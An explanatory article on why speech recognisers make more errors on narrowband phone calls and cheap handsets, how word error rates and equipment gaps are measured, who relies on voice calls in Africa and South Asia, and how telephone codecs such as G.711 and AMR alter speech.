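# Speech recognition over telephone lines and cheap phones: accuracy gaps and low-income users

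## What device bias in speech recognition means

A speech recogniser is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Banks, clinics and phone companies use recognisers to answer calls, and phone owners use them to dictate messages and give commands. A recogniser's accuracy depends on the speaker, the words spoken, the microphone and the network. Device bias is a systematic difference in accuracy between groups of people that comes from their equipment and connection, not from their voices. The concern is that it mainly affects people with little money, who may only be able to reach a service through an ordinary call on a basic phone.

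### How a recogniser learns

Engineers train a recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts. The recogniser predicts the text of a recording, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the transcript, then adjusts the recogniser's numerical settings so that the next prediction is slightly closer.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is well documented, and researchers often use it as a point of comparison. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe gathering 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and cutting it into 30-second pieces. For each piece, software measures the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands, over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. One half of the network, the encoder, turns those measurements into an internal representation. The other half, the decoder,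 writes the text bit by bit, choosing each bit from both the sound and the text already written. Because it also uses the earlier text, the decoder can fill an unclear stretch of poor audio with a likely but wrong word, leaving a sentence that reads normally.

Training sets have grown a great deal since. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba first trained a family of recognisers on about 40 million hours of recordings transcribed by other software. It then fine-tuned them, which means training them further for their intended use, on a much smaller set of recordings. A model's settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so the training recordings have already determined how it will handle a caller's speech.

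### Sampling rate and mismatch

A computer stores sound as a series of measurements of the sound wave, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. A wave needs at least two measurements per cycle, roughly one for the rise and one for the fall, so the highest frequency a recording can represent is half its sampling rate. At 8,000 samples per second, a recording captures nothing above 4,000 Hz. Any higher frequencies have to be filtered out before sampling, or they will appear in the recording as lower ones, according to the *Nyquist frequency* page in the manual for Praat, a phonetics program.

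An ordinary phone call uses 8,000 samples a second, and the network typically passes only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz, as Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) note in *TeleASR-Amharic*, their work on calls in Ethiopia. Engineers call such speech narrowband. Wideband speech has 16,000 samples a second and carries frequencies up to about 7,000 Hz, so it keeps much of the detail that separates an *s* from an *f*.

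Most speech models, including Whisper, require audio at 16,000 samples a second, according to *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026). Software can convert a phone call to that rate by calculating values between the real samples, but this does not restore the lost sound. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a working voice agent (a program that talks with callers) that receives audio converted from 8,000 samples a second to 16,000, with faint, flat noise where the higher frequencies of the voice would have been.

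A recogniser trained on clear wideband recordings has probably had little training on audio from telephone lines or cheap phones. Any difference between the audio a recogniser was trained on and the audio it receives is called mismatch. Mismatch can cause many more errors even when no phone is involved. Radford and colleagues report that recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, could match a human on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and still make about twice as many errors as a human on other collections.

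Phone calls tend to differ from training audio in several ways at once, so if a recogniser does badly on them, the line is only one of many possible causes. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, needed a recogniser for an Indian call centre and found that most public models and datasets had been designed for wideband recordings of people reading aloud. Their callers spoke spontaneously, in Hindi or Indian-accented English, over narrowband lines. Among the standard English collections, LibriSpeech is read speech at 16,000 samples a second, while Switchboard is telephone conversation at 8,000 (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*). Comparing scores on the two therefore also mixes the effect of the line with the effect of talking naturally.

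Recognition errors can come from mismatch, where the recogniser has not met similar audio in training, or from damage, where the microphone or line has removed information. Mismatched audio may still contain everything needed to identify the word, in which case more training on similar audio should help. If that information is gone, training can only improve the guessing. *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers took speech recorded simultaneously on eight devices, trained a separate copy of Whisper on each device's recordings, and tested every copy on every device. If mismatch were the main problem, each copy should do best on the device it was trained on. If damage were, the same devices should give the worst results with every copy.

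### Counting errors

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Someone writes down what the speaker really said, and a program finds the smallest number of changes that separates the recogniser's text from it. The changes are of three sorts: a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution), a missing word (a deletion) and an extra word (an insertion). WER is their sum divided by the number of words spoken:

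WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a caller says "send fifty shillings to my sister" and the recogniser returns "send fifteen shillings to sister". The output contains one substitution, "fifteen" for "fifty", and one deletion, "my". Two errors in six words make a word error rate (WER) of 33%. A lower WER is better. Inserted words also count as errors, so a recogniser that adds enough of them can score above 100%.

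A transcript whose only mistake is dropping "my" has a WER of 17%, and so does one whose only mistake is the amount. Dropping "my" would do no harm, but the wrong amount would send the sister thirty-five shillings too few. WER penalises harmless changes of wording as heavily as changes of meaning, and *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) cites several earlier studies that make this criticism. Some variants give more weight to important words, including Semantic-WER, which *WER is Unaware* (2025) lists, but plain WER remains the standard. This is a weakness for phone services because their calls are full of account numbers, balances, dates and amounts.

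WER also depends on how text is standardised before scoring. If the transcript has "fifty" and the recogniser writes "50", a simple word comparison counts an error. Marilign and colleagues therefore turn digits into Amharic words before scoring, and Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by up to half on several datasets after standardising such details. Two published figures are comparable only if both teams standardised their text in much the same way. For languages that do not put spaces between words, researchers often calculate a character error rate instead.

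A change in WER can be given in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 10% to 15% is an absolute rise of 5 percentage points and a relative rise of 50%, because 5 is half of 10. To compare groups, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) uses the max/min ratio, which is the WER of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. A ratio of 1 means equal error rates.

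These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two groups have WERs of 4% and 8% on clear audio, and 30% and 45% over a bad line. The max/min ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, which suggests greater equality, but the gap between the groups grows from 4 percentage points to 15. The better-served group also has the larger relative increase in WER (650%, against about 460%), though the other group's WER rises by more points. Ginjala and colleagues use the term "low-accuracy parity" for cases where a ratio looks good because every group has a high WER, and they recommend publishing each group's WER beside any ratio.

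### Three gaps, and a swap of phones

People who say that a recogniser works badly for the poor may mean any of three gaps. The channel gap is the difference in WER when the same speaker uses a different line. "Channel" here means everything the network does to speech between the caller's phone and the recogniser, though many papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, also call a microphone a channel. The handset gap is the difference when the same speaker uses a different phone on the same line. The speaker-group gap is the difference that remains between groups of speakers on the same equipment, whether it comes from accent, dialect, age or something else.

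A thought experiment helps to separate them. Grace sells vegetables and owns a feature phone, a basic mobile with a keypad and few or no apps. To send money, she calls her bank's automated line. Daniel, a lawyer, gives the same instruction to the bank's app on a new smartphone, which sends wideband audio over the internet. Both sit in the same quiet room, to exclude market noise, and say "send fifty shillings to my sister" and a few hundred similar sentences. They then swap phones and repeat the sentences.

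If the errors stay with the person, the speakers explain the difference. If the errors move with the phone, the equipment does. The swap cannot divide the blame between handset and line, though, because both changed hands together. For that, Grace also has to make her ordinary call from Daniel's smartphone. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Speaker | Phone | Line | WER |
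|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | feature phone | ordinary call | 24% |
| Grace | smartphone | ordinary call | 21% |
| Grace | smartphone | wideband app | 14% |
| Daniel | smartphone | wideband app | 10% |
| Daniel | feature phone | ordinary call | 20% |

Before the swap, Grace is 14 points worse off than Daniel. The handset accounts for 3 of those points, the channel for 7 and the difference between the speakers for 4. The gap can be divided this way because the feature phone and the ordinary call together make both speakers' results 10 points worse. Had Daniel scored 15% in the last row, the same equipment would have worsened Grace's result by twice as much as his, and it would no longer make sense to ask how much of the difference was due to the phone.

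Comparing two people cannot establish a difference between groups. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers in each group when speakers within a group typically vary by 15 points. Recording more sentences from the same few people does not make up for having too few speakers.

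Researchers can rarely have speakers swap phones. They usually compare groups as they find them, so an effect of the equipment can look like a difference between the speakers. In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups whose speech was equally easy to recognise, then added a nuisance factor, which could represent a bad phone, that raised the expected number of errors by about 11%. When this factor affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's, simply comparing WERs gave a significant difference between the groups in 83% of the simulated runs. A sound test should do so in about 5%. Including the factor as a variable in the statistical model brought the false alarms back down to 5%. This correction requires a record of who used which phone, which datasets often lack.

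Researchers who want to know whether a recogniser works equally well across accents or ethnic groups have good reason to record everyone in identical conditions, and Herron and colleagues recommend attention to this. Such a dataset can measure the speaker-group gap, but it cannot reveal device bias because it contains no differences in equipment.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case that recognisers give poor people worse service because of their devices has three premises:

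1. People with low incomes reach recognisers more often through narrowband calls and cheap handsets.
2. Recognisers are less accurate on such audio.
3. Deployed systems leave that loss unrepaired.

Therefore these people get worse service because of their equipment.

Figures on phone ownership by income would only partly support the claim about access. Someone can own a feature phone and never use speech recognition on it, and a rich person with a new smartphone may still call the bank on an ordinary line. Better evidence would be a record of who uses speech recognition, over what kind of connection and from which handset, broken down by income.

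Testing the claim about accuracy requires recent recognisers and matched recordings, meaning the same speech over different lines or on different phones. Marilign and colleagues come close to this for phone lines. They recorded eight speakers reading scripted customer-service dialogues in a studio, then degraded copies of the recordings with software that imitates various phone connections, so the speaker and wording stay constant. They concede that the imitation may not fully capture real conditions. Results from simulated lines therefore need some checking against real ones. The team had real calls from the operator Ethio Telecom but could not publish them because they contain names, phone numbers and payment details. Researchers elsewhere are likely to face the same obstacle.

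Whether a deployed system corrects for the accuracy lost on phone audio depends on the product. A public model may do badly on phone audio while a bank's own system, fine-tuned on thousands of its customers' calls, does well, so testing the public model reveals little about the bank's. A researcher would have to test the system that callers actually reach, or at least know what audio its makers trained it on, and companies do not always publish that.

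The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for the same people. Phone habits in rural Kenya, a laboratory result on American English and an audit of an Indian call centre would not together establish it for any one group. The most direct evidence would come from a single study that recorded each caller's income, handset, line and WER, then checked how much of the WER gap between rich and poor callers disappeared when their equipment was the same.

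A higher WER also doesn't by itself show that callers get worse service. Suppose the bank's system misrecognizes Grace's "fifty" as "fifteen". If it reads the amount back and asks her to confirm it before sending the money, she loses half a minute. Without that check, either she can't use the service or her sister receives too little money. Researchers need to examine completed calls as well as transcripts to know which of these happened.

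## Who relies on ordinary phone calls and cheap phones

The first premise is about how people with low incomes reach speech recognisers, but most of the relevant statistics count phone owners and internet users rather than callers.

### Phones and mobile internet

The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, reported in September 2026 that 4.8 billion people use mobile internet on their own device and 3.4 billion do not. More than 90% of those 3.4 billion live within reach of a mobile broadband network. Some of them go online with someone else's phone, and the GSMA estimated their number at 710 million in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

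The differences between regions are large. At the end of 2024 they looked like this, as shares of the whole population:

| Region | Use mobile internet on their own device | Live within coverage but do not | Live outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| South Asia | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| World | 58% | 38% | 4% |

Missing networks explain only a small part of the shortfall in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the price of a phone explains more. According to the GSMA, handset cost is the biggest barrier to mobile internet in the low- and middle-income countries it surveys, ahead of a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled handsets cost the poorest fifth of people in such countries 44% of an average month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

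That was an improvement on the 87% that Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa's connectivity, report says* gives for the same group, from the GSMA's previous yearly report. The improvement may not last, because memory chips cost over twice as much by early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and their price rose another 80–90% in the next three months. The GSMA blames demand from AI data centres and says sales of phones under $100 are collapsing. If that continues, some people who would have bought a first smartphone will keep their basic phones for longer.

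A smartphone in Africa costs about 26% of monthly economic output per person, but the poorest 40% pay up to 67% of their monthly income for one, the GSMA's head of Africa told African Business in *Cheaper smartphones can close Africa's digital divide, says GSMA* (2026). In 2024, 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone, compared with 56% worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*.

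Women and rural people are also less likely to be online. In low- and middle-income countries, 74% of men and 65% of women use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, which makes women 12% less likely than men to use it. The GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) gives a similar gap of 13% for smartphone ownership. The gap in internet use is about twice as wide in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and it tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in urban ones. The GSMA (2025) estimates that rural adults are 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet. If women and rural people also call from basic phones more often, a high WER among rural women may partly reflect their phones.

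### Who can call but cannot use an app

Two-thirds of the 3.1 billion people who live within mobile internet coverage but do not use it own no mobile phone, according to the GSMA's *Trends in Mobile Internet Connectivity*, so many people who are offline do not rely on phone calls either. These roughly 2 billion people include some children and probably many of the very poorest. They can reach a voice service only by borrowing a phone. Because they seldom speak to a recogniser, one that handles phone calls badly does them little direct harm.

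The remaining third, roughly a billion people, own a phone but do not use mobile internet. They are the people most likely to depend on ordinary calls to reach a speech recogniser. Some people who are online face similar limits. Semafor reports that 60% of mobile internet subscribers in Africa use a feature phone or a 3G smartphone, the highest share in the world. Such a phone may load a simple web page but run a speech-streaming app poorly.

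The case is weaker for the United States. The GSMA estimates that about 60 million people there live within coverage but do not use mobile internet. The estimate is drawn from the whole population, so it includes small children. It may also include adults who go online only through a home connection and elderly people of any income who are content with a landline. Enrolment in Lifeline, the federal programme that subsidises phone or internet service for low-income households, would identify poorer customers more directly. But households can use a subsidised plan with a smartphone, so enrolment figures would not show how they reach a bank or a benefits office.

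### Services people reach by calling

Several companies have built voice services on the assumption that many people can make phone calls but can do little else with their phones. Viamo, a Canadian company, runs one where callers dial a local number and ask a question aloud. Software turns the speech into text, a language model writes an answer using material chosen for that country, and a synthetic voice reads it out. According to Techsoma, callers don't need a smartphone, a data bundle or the ability to read. Viamo first tried the service in Zambia in May 2023 and later introduced it in Ghana and Nigeria.

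Kehinde Olutubosun, a Nigerian user of the service, is visually impaired and has no smartphone. TechCentral reports that Olutubosun is keen on geography and animals but had struggled to find information about them. People can use the service for as little as 10 naira, less than one US cent. If the service misrecognises a question, a user like Olutubosun has no obvious remedy except to ask again.

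Nigeria has at least two similar services. The GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap* describes an automated farming hotline that the company Crop2Cash opened in July 2024. A year later KrosAI launched Oracle, an assistant that people can call from places with poor internet access. According to TechCabal's *KrosAI is building for Africans without smartphones*, the company's voice tools then worked best with Nigerian, South African, Kenyan and Ghanaian English, and support for more local languages was still in development. Someone who speaks only Hausa may therefore have more trouble with the language than with the phone connection.

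Some small financial institutions also use speech recognition. TechCabal's *Kenyan AI startup bets on local dialects as proof gap remains* describes a voice agent that answers questions about loans, interest rates and branches at Natcon Sacco, a Kenyan savings co-operative with just over 280 members. A mistake there usually means a wrong or useless answer, which is less serious than a wrong transfer. Spoken transfers like Grace's are still less common than typed ones. Customers with feature phones generally send mobile money by typing the amount into text menus, so much of poor people's phone banking involves no speech recognition.

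Developers have tried speech technology most in farm advice. During field trials, an Indian voice agent handled more than 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of live conversation with farmers in Telugu and Tamil, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026). The farmers complained that even correct answers sounded like a textbook, so the developers fine-tuned the models on recorded conversations between farmers and scientists. Minutes of use are a poor measure of success, though, because a farmer who has to ask the same question three times adds more minutes than one who asks it once.

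*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes trial services with voice interfaces that five groups of organisations built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The research firm 60 Decibels then studied over 800 smallholder farmers, 38% of them women. A survey of that size could test whether low-income people rely on ordinary calls and cheap phones if it also recorded each person's income, handset and connection.

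### A week of calls in western Kenya

MsingiAI, a Kenyan company, ran a one-week trial of a voice agent named Nia with farmers in Busia and Ahero who work with Hello Tractor, a tractor-hire company. The Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026) summarises the company's account, published on 14 September 2026, in *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識*. The farmers called Nia on ordinary phones and spoke Swahili, and they could switch into English. The calls used airtime, so the farmers did not need a data plan.

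Like Viamo's service, Nia connects a speech recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice to a phone line. MsingiAI reported problems with background noise and occasional hallucinations, which are fluent output with no basis in what the caller said or in fact. One of its improvements was to have Nia ask for clarification when it had not recognised something properly.

The trial shows that farmers can hold a conversation with such an agent over an ordinary call. It provides much weaker evidence about accuracy, because 林承志 gives neither a WER nor the number of farmers. It also does not separate the causes of error. A hallucination might begin in the recogniser or in the language model, which can invent an answer to a correctly transcribed question. 林承志 suggests keeping the original audio, the transcript and the reply from each test so that developers can see which step failed.

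Even if a recogniser failed, the phone line might not be the cause, because several features of Kenyan speech would make recognition harder even on a perfect line. The doctoral researcher Catherine Mangare says in an interview cited by 林承志 that Kenyans often switch between Swahili and English within a sentence, and sometimes within a word. Accents also change how people pronounce place names. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University adds that Sheng, an urban speech based on Swahili, changes so quickly that collections of recordings go out of date.

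Published scores for Swahili are of limited help in judging how well speech recognition works on phone calls. In March 2026, Hillary Mutisya and John Mugane reached a word error rate (WER) of 3.24% on 1,000 test recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. None of the test speakers appeared in the labelled training recordings, so the result fairly measures how the recogniser handles new voices reading aloud. A farmer in Busia asking about a late tractor would be speaking spontaneously into different equipment, and there may be engine noise in the background.

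### What an error costs the caller

The most obvious cost is airtime. 林承志 notes that waiting and repeating make a call more expensive, and recommends recording how long each exchange takes and whether callers manage to correct mistakes. How much this matters depends on the task. Long numbers are hard because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong.

Suppose Grace's bank asks callers to say a ten-digit account number. With invented figures, the recogniser gets each digit right 98% of the time on a good line and 95% of the time on a poor one. If errors strike digits independently, the chance of getting the whole number right is

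good line: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

poor line: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The bank reads the number back, and a caller who hears a mistake can try again, for up to three attempts in total. About 0.6% of callers on the good line fail all three, compared with 6.5% on the poor one. That is roughly ten times as many failed calls, from a line with two and a half times as many wrong digits.

The poor line adds little airtime. If an attempt takes 20 seconds, the average caller on the poor line spends about seven seconds more on the number than the average caller on the good line. A conversation with many questions would multiply that difference, but for a single number the main harm is to the few callers who never get through.

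Real attempts are not independent, either. If the line has removed the sound that distinguishes two digits, it will probably do so again on the second and third try. Some callers would then fail repeatedly while others succeeded at once, and an average over all calls would hide how badly the service worked for those who failed.

An app makes such mistakes easier to fix. Daniel can see the number on his screen and retype the wrong digit. Grace, listening on her phone, has to compare ten spoken digits with the ones she remembers or has written down, and if one is wrong she may have to say them all again. The bank could text her the number to check before it moves any money. That would help if she reads easily, but some people use a voice service because they find reading difficult.

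Callers have no way to spot some errors. If a recogniser drops a place name or the word "not", the language model answers a different question, and the answer may sound sensible. A farmer who asks when to plant beans in Ahero could receive a good planting date for somewhere else. Reading back the question would catch this but make the call longer. *AfriVox-v2*, a 2026 test of speech recognition that 林承志 also describes, scores sentences with numbers and names separately, which shows these risks better than overall WER does.

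Human staff can help with some of these calls. According to the GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*, Farmerline, a Ghanaian company that advises farmers by phone, uses software to search transcripts for signs of frustration or for subjects that need more help, then passes those cases to a helpline worker. But if a speech recogniser produces the transcripts and turns an angry complaint into a polite question, the software may not alert anyone.

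Callers who give up are easy to miss. If a benefits office judges its phone line's speech agent by the share of calls that never reach a member of staff, a claimant who hangs up after three failed attempts to give a claim number counts as a success, just like one who gets a correct answer. Worse recognition could therefore improve the office's figures. To detect this, the office would need to know whether claimants who gave up called back, visited in person or lost a payment.

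### Wealthy callers on the same line

Rich people also phone banks and government offices, and a smartphone on an ordinary call sends much the same narrowband audio as any other phone. A lawyer shouting into a car's speakerphone may be harder to recognise than a low-income caller in a quiet kitchen. If rich and poor people used the phone equally often, and the line affected them equally, the line could not explain a difference in word error rate (WER) between them.

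How often people use the phone line still matters. Suppose the bank's recogniser fails on 10% of requests by phone and 2% of those through the app. Grace makes every request by phone, so 10% of hers fail. Daniel makes one request in ten by phone and the rest through the app, so 2.8% of his fail. Grace's requests fail more than three times as often, even though the phone line is equally accurate for both of them. A company that tested only its phone line, and found equal word error rates for rich and poor callers, would miss this difference.

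They also differ in what they can do after a failed call. Daniel opens the app or the website, or drives to a branch. Grace may have to pay for a bus and close her stall for the morning. This difference would remain even if both phoned equally often, and it probably matters more than a few extra seconds of airtime. It also depends on the service, because Grace can get help another way if the bank has a branch beside the market or the helpline quickly connects callers to a person.

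A caller's phone is also an unreliable guide to the audio quality of a call. Some basic phones now support wideband calls, and someone with a cheap smartphone and a little data can send wideband speech through an app. A wideband call needs support at every step from the caller's phone to the recogniser, and one older link in the network is enough to reduce it to narrowband. Grace's basic phone might therefore deliver better audio on one call than Daniel's smartphone does on another. Researchers have to check the call itself to know what audio the recogniser received, because they can't reliably infer it from the caller's income or phone model.

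## What a telephone line does to speech

When Grace asks her bank to send fifty shillings to her sister, several pieces of equipment alter the word "fifty" before it reaches the recogniser. Her phone's microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, and filters remove the highest and lowest frequencies. A codec, which compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end, reduces the word to a few thousand bits for the radio link to the nearest mast. The networks between the mast and the bank usually convert the call to a second codec. The bank's software then converts the audio to 16,000 samples a second and measures the energy in each frequency band, and the recogniser works only from those measurements.

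Some of these steps destroy part of the word, while others change its form but keep its content. Cheap microphones cause further losses, so we assume for now that Grace's is a good one.

### Which sounds the phone band removes

Tests of filtered speech at Bell Laboratories in the early 20th century strongly influenced the choice of the ordinary phone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz. Monson, Hunter and colleagues (2014), in *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*, report that listeners scored about 95% with everything above 4,000 Hz removed, which made a wider band look unnecessary. But the tests used human listeners rather than speech recognizers, and the engineers wanted conversation to be intelligible, which is easier than getting every word right.

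Telephone lines carry vowels well. A speaker's mouth and throat resonate at certain frequencies, called formants, and the lowest two or three largely identify the vowel. Princeton University's *Nominal male vowel speech sounds and first three formant frequencies* lists typical values for men, based on a 1952 study by Peterson and Barney. The first vowel in "fifty" is the one in "bit", and the second is roughly the one in "beet". Of the formants listed for these two vowels, only the lowest one for "beet" falls outside the telephone band, by 30 Hz.

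Telephone lines carry consonants such as "s" and "f" less well. Speakers make these sounds by forcing air through a narrow gap, which produces a hiss with much of its energy at high frequencies. The consonant figures below are average peaks from recordings of 20 English speakers, cited in a review by Monson and colleagues. Each figure covers both a sound and its voiced partner, such as "s" and "z".

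| Sound | Strongest frequencies | Inside 300–3,400 Hz? |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel in "bit" | 390, 1,990 and 2,550 Hz (men) | Yes |
| Vowel in "beet" | 270, 2,290 and 3,010 Hz (men) | All but the lowest |
| "sh" | 3,300 Hz (men), 4,300 Hz (women) | Men's peak only, narrowly |
| "s" | 6,200 Hz (men), 7,500 Hz (women) | No |
| "f" | 7,800 Hz (men), 7,600 Hz (women) | No, but the energy is widely spread |

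Other measurements of "s" give lower peaks, partly because the methods differ. *Classification of Fricative Consonants for Speech Enhancement in Hearing Devices* (Kong, Mullangi and Kokkinakis, 2014) reports a median of 4,625 Hz for "s" and "z" in a large collection of American speech. *Beyond spectral moments* gives an average of 6,769 Hz for children and cites values of roughly 4,400 to 6,300 Hz for adolescents, lower when the lips are rounded. All these figures are above 3,400 Hz, so the typical "s" loses its peak on an ordinary call.

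The evidence on "f" is less consistent. Kong and colleagues put the median peak for a group made up of "f", "v" and the two "th" sounds at only 1,750 Hz, thousands of hertz below the figure in the table. This is probably because these sounds spread their energy so evenly that the peak can fall at almost any frequency. The average frequency of the group's energy was 3,989 Hz, though they measured only from 1,000 to 8,000 Hz, which affects the average. A phone line therefore removes much of an "f" but leaves a recognisable share of it.

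The larger problem is telling "s" from "f". According to phonetics teaching material from Macquarie University, the spectrum of "s" closely resembles that of "f" up to about 3,000 Hz, then rises steeply to its peak. The phone band ends just where the two sounds begin to differ. The physicist Lord Rayleigh noticed in 1908 that they were hard to distinguish without the high frequencies. The puff of air after a "t" has a similar high peak, so a phone line also removes part of the "t" in "fifty".

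Other clues to these sounds survive the phone line. Jongman, Wayland and Wong, in *Acoustic characteristics of English fricatives*, measured the sounds' length and loudness as well as their spectrum, and noted that no single measure had identified them with high accuracy. An "s" is usually louder than an "f", and each slightly changes the start of the next vowel at frequencies the line carries. Context also helps, since no similar-sounding word fits in place of "sister" in Grace's sentence. "Sixty", the amount most easily confused with "fifty", contains a "k" that a recogniser can use to tell them apart. A surname spelled aloud offers far fewer clues, because the names of the letters S and F differ only in the consonant.

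The upper frequencies of speech carry some of the same information as the lower ones. Richard Lippmann demonstrated this by removing everything between 800 and 3,150 Hz, which is most of the phone band. Three listeners still identified 92% of one woman's consonants, compared with 44% when they heard only the sound below 800 Hz. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* (2021) cites an estimate that the frequencies above 3,400 Hz add about 20% to the speech information available to a listener. Most calls remain intelligible without those frequencies because of this duplication, but they carry less duplicate information to compensate for other problems with the sound.

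Telephone transmission can also distort the frequencies it keeps. *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance*, a paper on how people recognise voices, notes that frequencies near the bottom of the band shift upwards and those near the top shift downwards. This moves the lowest formant of the vowel in "beet" closer to that of the vowel in "bit". The two vowels usually remain distinct because their second formants are 300 Hz apart and well inside the band.

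### How G.711 stores each sample

G.711 is the standard codec of the fixed telephone network. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecoms standards, lists the ITU's *G.711* (1988) as still in force. It represents speech as 8,000 samples a second, each stored in 8 bits:

8,000 samples × 8 bits = 64,000 bits a second, or 64 kbit/s

Eight bits allow 256 values, which is one bit for the sign and about 127 steps of loudness in each direction. Evenly spaced steps would be too coarse for quiet sounds such as "f". G.711 therefore places the steps close together near silence and further apart at high volume. The version in use in North America and Japan, called μ-law, follows this curve:

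F(x) = sgn(x) × ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

Here x is the sample as a fraction of the largest value the system can handle, between −1 and 1, and sgn(x) is its sign. Take a quiet sample at 1% of full scale:

F(0.01) = ln(3.55) / ln(256) ≈ 0.228

0.228 × 127 ≈ 29

On the μ-law curve, a sample at 1% of full scale lands near level 29 of 127, and the next level up is only about 6% larger. With even steps, the sample would land at about level 1, together with every other sample between roughly 0.4% and 1.2% of full scale, and much of the detail in a quiet "f" would be lost.

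This leaves wider steps for loud sounds. The upper half of the range has about 16 levels, where even steps would provide 64. Each step is still only a few per cent of the sample's size, so the rounding error is small relative to the sound. The receiver cannot undo the rounding, but it rarely matters much to a listener. Most other countries use A-law, which works on the same principle with a slightly different curve.

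G.711 remains very common. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio*, published traffic figures from Infobip, the communications company where they work. In the second half of 2024, its 41 data centres handled about 4.3 billion calls that used the codecs of the public telephone network:

| Codec | Calls |
|---|---|
| G.711, A-law | 2,579,290,920 |
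| G.711, μ-law | 1,701,341,847 |
| G.729A | 2,313,558 |

G.711 carried over 99% of them. G.729A, which needs only 8 kbit/s, carried about one call in 1,850.

These figures cover one company and leave out calls that its equipment did not convert. They also count only traditional telephone codecs, so internet calls in wideband do not lower G.711's share. The figures show little about the phones people call from. Grace's mobile, for example, would use a different codec on the radio link, and the network would convert the call to G.711 before it reached a platform like Infobip's. The figures are nonetheless good evidence that narrowband audio is still normal where businesses receive calls.

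### How mobile codecs save data

Phones near a mast share its radio capacity, so engineers designed mobile codecs to use much less data than G.711. The original codec for GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, uses 13 kbit/s. Its successor, AMR, can change its rate during a call. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* gives AMR's usual range as 5.9 to 12.2 kbit/s. AMR-WB, the wideband version, uses 12.65 to 23.85 kbit/s.

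| Codec | Frequencies carried | Data rate | Bits for 20 milliseconds of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 300–3,400 Hz | 64 kbit/s | 1,280 |
| GSM (original) | 300–3,400 Hz | 13 kbit/s | 260 |
| AMR | 300–3,400 Hz | 5.9–12.2 kbit/s | 118–244 |
| AMR-WB | 50–7,000 Hz | 12.65–23.85 kbit/s | 253–477 |

Mobile codecs achieve this by sending a description of the voice, from which the receiver builds a similar sound. They treat speech as a buzz or hiss that passes through a tube, the mouth and throat, whose shape changes slowly. In AMR, the phone first finds the ten weights that best predict each sample from the ten before it:

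predicted s(n) = a₁s(n−1) + a₂s(n−2) + … + a₁₀s(n−10)

The weights a₁ to a₁₀ describe the resonances of the mouth and throat, so they carry most of what identifies a vowel. To describe what the prediction misses, the phone sends the pitch of the voice and the number of an entry in a long table of short pulse patterns. It chooses the entry by rebuilding the speech with many candidates and comparing each result with the original. The receiver looks up the entry in its own copy of the table and uses it to rebuild the sound. The original GSM codec uses the same kind of prediction, but sends a thinned-out copy of what the prediction misses instead of a table entry number.

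The codec's model of speech fits the vowels in "fifty" well because a vowel repeats almost the same wave many times a second. An "f" is an irregular hiss, so the receiver produces a different hiss with about the same loudness and tone, and a listener seldom needs the exact one. The fit is worse for sounds that do not come from a single voice, so traffic or a second speaker near Grace's stall can make the codec reproduce both the noise and her words poorly.

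What the phone leaves out of the description never reaches the network and cannot be recovered later. How much that matters depends on the bit rate. In *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss*, 36 people with hearing loss recognised significantly fewer words with AMR at about 5.9 kbit/s, which the researchers describe as typical of mobile calls, than at 12.2 kbit/s. Results at the higher rate did not differ significantly from those with G.711. These were human listeners, and a recogniser trained on AMR speech might tolerate the lower rate better or worse than they did.

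### Lost packets

The phone sends its description of the voice in packets, each usually holding 20 milliseconds of speech. Interference or a weak signal can ruin a packet on the radio link, and congestion can delay one in the network. In a live call, a packet that arrives too late is useless because the receiver has already played something in its place. With a recorded voice message, the phone can resend missing packets before anyone listens.

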